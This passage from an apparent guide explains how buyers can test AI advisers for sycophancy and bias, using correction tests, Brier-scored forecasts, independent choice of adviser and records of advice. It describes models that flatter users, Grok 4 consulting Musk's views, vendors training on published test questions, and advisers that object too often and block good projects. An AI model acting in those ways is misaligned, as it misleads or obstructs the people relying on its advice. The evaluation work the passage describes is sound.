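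A stubborn adviser does well if the buyer only ever makes empty objections. To catch it, the buyer should also correct some wrong answers with good evidence, such as an invoice or a passage from the relevant law. Suppose three advisers each face 50 empty objections to correct answers and 50 sound corrections of wrong ones:

| Adviser | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
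|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Flattering | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Stubborn | 49 | 5 | 54 |

A buyer who counted only the correct answers kept would choose the stubborn adviser, which has the worst total.

The test takes just a few hours, but it works only for questions with known answers. An adviser may stick to its answers about tax rates and still change its advice on strategy to please the user. It would then do well on this test but show a large gap in the test with opposite leanings. A vendor can also train its model on published test questions. If the model does much better on those than on questions the buyer has written, the published score is probably misleading.

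### 3. Score dated forecasts

A user can test an adviser by asking for the probability of an event by a certain date and writing down what will count as the event happening. The user can then calculate the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an adviser gives every project a 90% chance of success, but only half succeed. Each success scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.41. An adviser that said 50% every time would score 0.25. In general, if events happen with probability *q* and the adviser always says *p*, its expected score is

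*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is the uncertainty that nobody could remove while giving all the projects the same probability. The second part is the penalty for a wrong probability. It is zero when *p* = *q*, so an adviser can't improve its expected score by exaggerating in either direction.

Now suppose that half of the projects are strong and have an 80% chance of success, while the other half are weak and have a 20% chance:

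| What the adviser says | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every project | 0.41 |
| 10% for every project | 0.41 |
| 50% for every project | 0.25 |
| 80% for strong projects and 20% for weak ones | 0.16 |

An adviser that is always pessimistic scores as badly as one that is always optimistic. An adviser that gives every project a 50% chance of success scores better than either, but it doesn't help anyone choose between projects. A buyer should therefore look for an adviser whose forecasts score better than using the organisation's past success rate as the forecast for every project.

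Forecasts can also reveal errors that don't come from trying to please the user. Boing Boing's *Harvard* gives a second-hand account of a study in which ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's share price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and its errors were 13% larger, apparently because its training data lacked much of the negative coverage in the Chinese press.

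For quantities such as sales, the buyer can ask for ranges that each have an 80% chance of containing the result, then check whether about 80% of results fall inside their ranges. People need this test too. The 2024 version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* cites a survey in which company executives gave 80% ranges for stock market returns, and only 36% of the results fell inside them.

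The main drawback is the wait for results. After five independent projects, an adviser that always says 90% would score better than one that always says 50% about 19% of the time. After twenty projects, the chance falls to about 2%. The results will take longer to become reliable if all the projects depend on the same economy, since a boom can make any optimistic adviser look skilled. Testing the adviser on past events is faster, but its training data may include the outcomes, so the events should be more recent than that data.

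The buyer can check short-range forecasts soonest, and some of these should be milestones from the adviser's long-range forecasts. The buyer should also keep old long-range forecasts to see whether the adviser nearly always revises them downwards.

This test can't score a warning that leads the company to cancel a project, because nobody finds out whether the warning was right. An adviser that objects too often could therefore block good projects for years without hurting its score. The company can partly fix this by also scoring forecasts of things that will happen anyway, such as a competitor's sales or the price of steel. It could also go ahead with a few small projects that the adviser opposed.

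### 4. Keep the choice of adviser away from the person whose plan it judges

A project head shouldn't choose the AI system that will assess the project, pay for it from the project's budget or write its instructions. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after several changes, including one that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. In a company, the audit committee could choose the adviser and pay for it from a central budget.

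The committee also has to control how many times anyone can ask the adviser about a plan. AI systems can give different answers to the same question, as the Grok tests showed. If an adviser wrongly approves an unsound plan only 10% of the time, a project head who can ask ten times and keep the most favorable answer has a 65% chance of getting an approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the answers are independent. The company should fix the number of runs in advance and give the board every answer.

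Separation makes decisions slower, and the committee will know less about the project than its head does. It can also fail without anyone breaking the rules, because the project team usually writes the description that the adviser reads and may leave out awkward facts. To detect this, a second team could describe a random sample of projects from the original documents and compare the adviser's verdicts on the two sets of descriptions. If the second descriptions regularly get worse verdicts, the first ones were probably slanted.

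The committee may have its own preferences, or report to a chief executive who does. Changing advisers soon after an unwelcome report is a warning sign, especially if the new adviser approves more projects but the number that succeed does not rise. The US procurement order has a similar weakness, because the administration that sets the neutrality rule also decides which vendors have broken it.

### 5. Record the advice before the decision

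The record should include the date, the version of the model, the full question, any standing instructions, the complete answer, and what the decision-maker thought before asking. The Nvidia experiment could measure ChatGPT's effect only because participants had written down a forecast before they consulted it. A company that does the same can later compare the decision-maker's first estimate, the estimate after the advice, and the result. If the second estimate is usually further from the result than the first, the adviser is making decisions worse, even if people enjoy using it.

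Recording takes a few minutes for each decision, and it may discourage managers from asking about the risks that most need discussion, because lawyers may be able to demand the records after an accident. Managers may also try out questions on a private chatbot and submit only the version that gets a favourable answer. Signs of this would include official advice that is almost always favourable, or questions that come with suspiciously polished arguments for one side. Letting staff ask exploratory questions without filing the answers might reduce the temptation, as long as the final assessment uses a neutral description written by someone else.

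Vendors sometimes change a model without changing its name, and a good record for the old version is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. A buyer should repeat the first two tests after every update. OMB's guidance suggests that agencies consider asking vendors for new documents when they add AI features.

### What ordinary users can find out

Most individuals won't score forecasts for a year before choosing a chatbot, so they depend on tests that other people publish. Federal rules partly meet this need. Under OMB's guidance, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and at least one "card", a document that summarises how a model works, its risks and its test results. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and for the methods and results of bias tests. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026)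 gave the department's contracting staff instructions for applying the guidance. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

These documents go to the agencies, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish them. Reports of bad answers can go straight to the vendor, so other users may never hear about them. The published cards vary in quality. According to Hickok, xAI eventually published a card for Grok 4 in which it acknowledged sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce them. The card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

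Even full disclosure under these rules might not reveal that a model flatters its users. The guidance suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, such as the same request about a Republican and a Democrat. A model could treat the two politicians identically and still agree with whatever each user believed. Publishing the system prompt isn't enough either, since Grok 4's prompt didn't indicate that the model would look up Musk's opinions.

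A more useful label would report how often a product raises objections when the user wants them and when the user doesn't, how often it keeps correct answers under pressure, and how often it accepts good corrections. Someone other than the developer should run the tests on the app people actually use, and should keep some questions secret so developers can't train for them. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 54 models shows that comparing many systems is feasible.

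Until such labels exist, anyone can run the test with opposite leanings in about ten minutes. A couple could describe the house with cracked walls to the adviser twice, first as buyers who love it and then as buyers who want an excuse to withdraw. If the cracks are a minor repair in one answer and a reason to walk away in the other, the couple should ignore both answers and pay for a survey.
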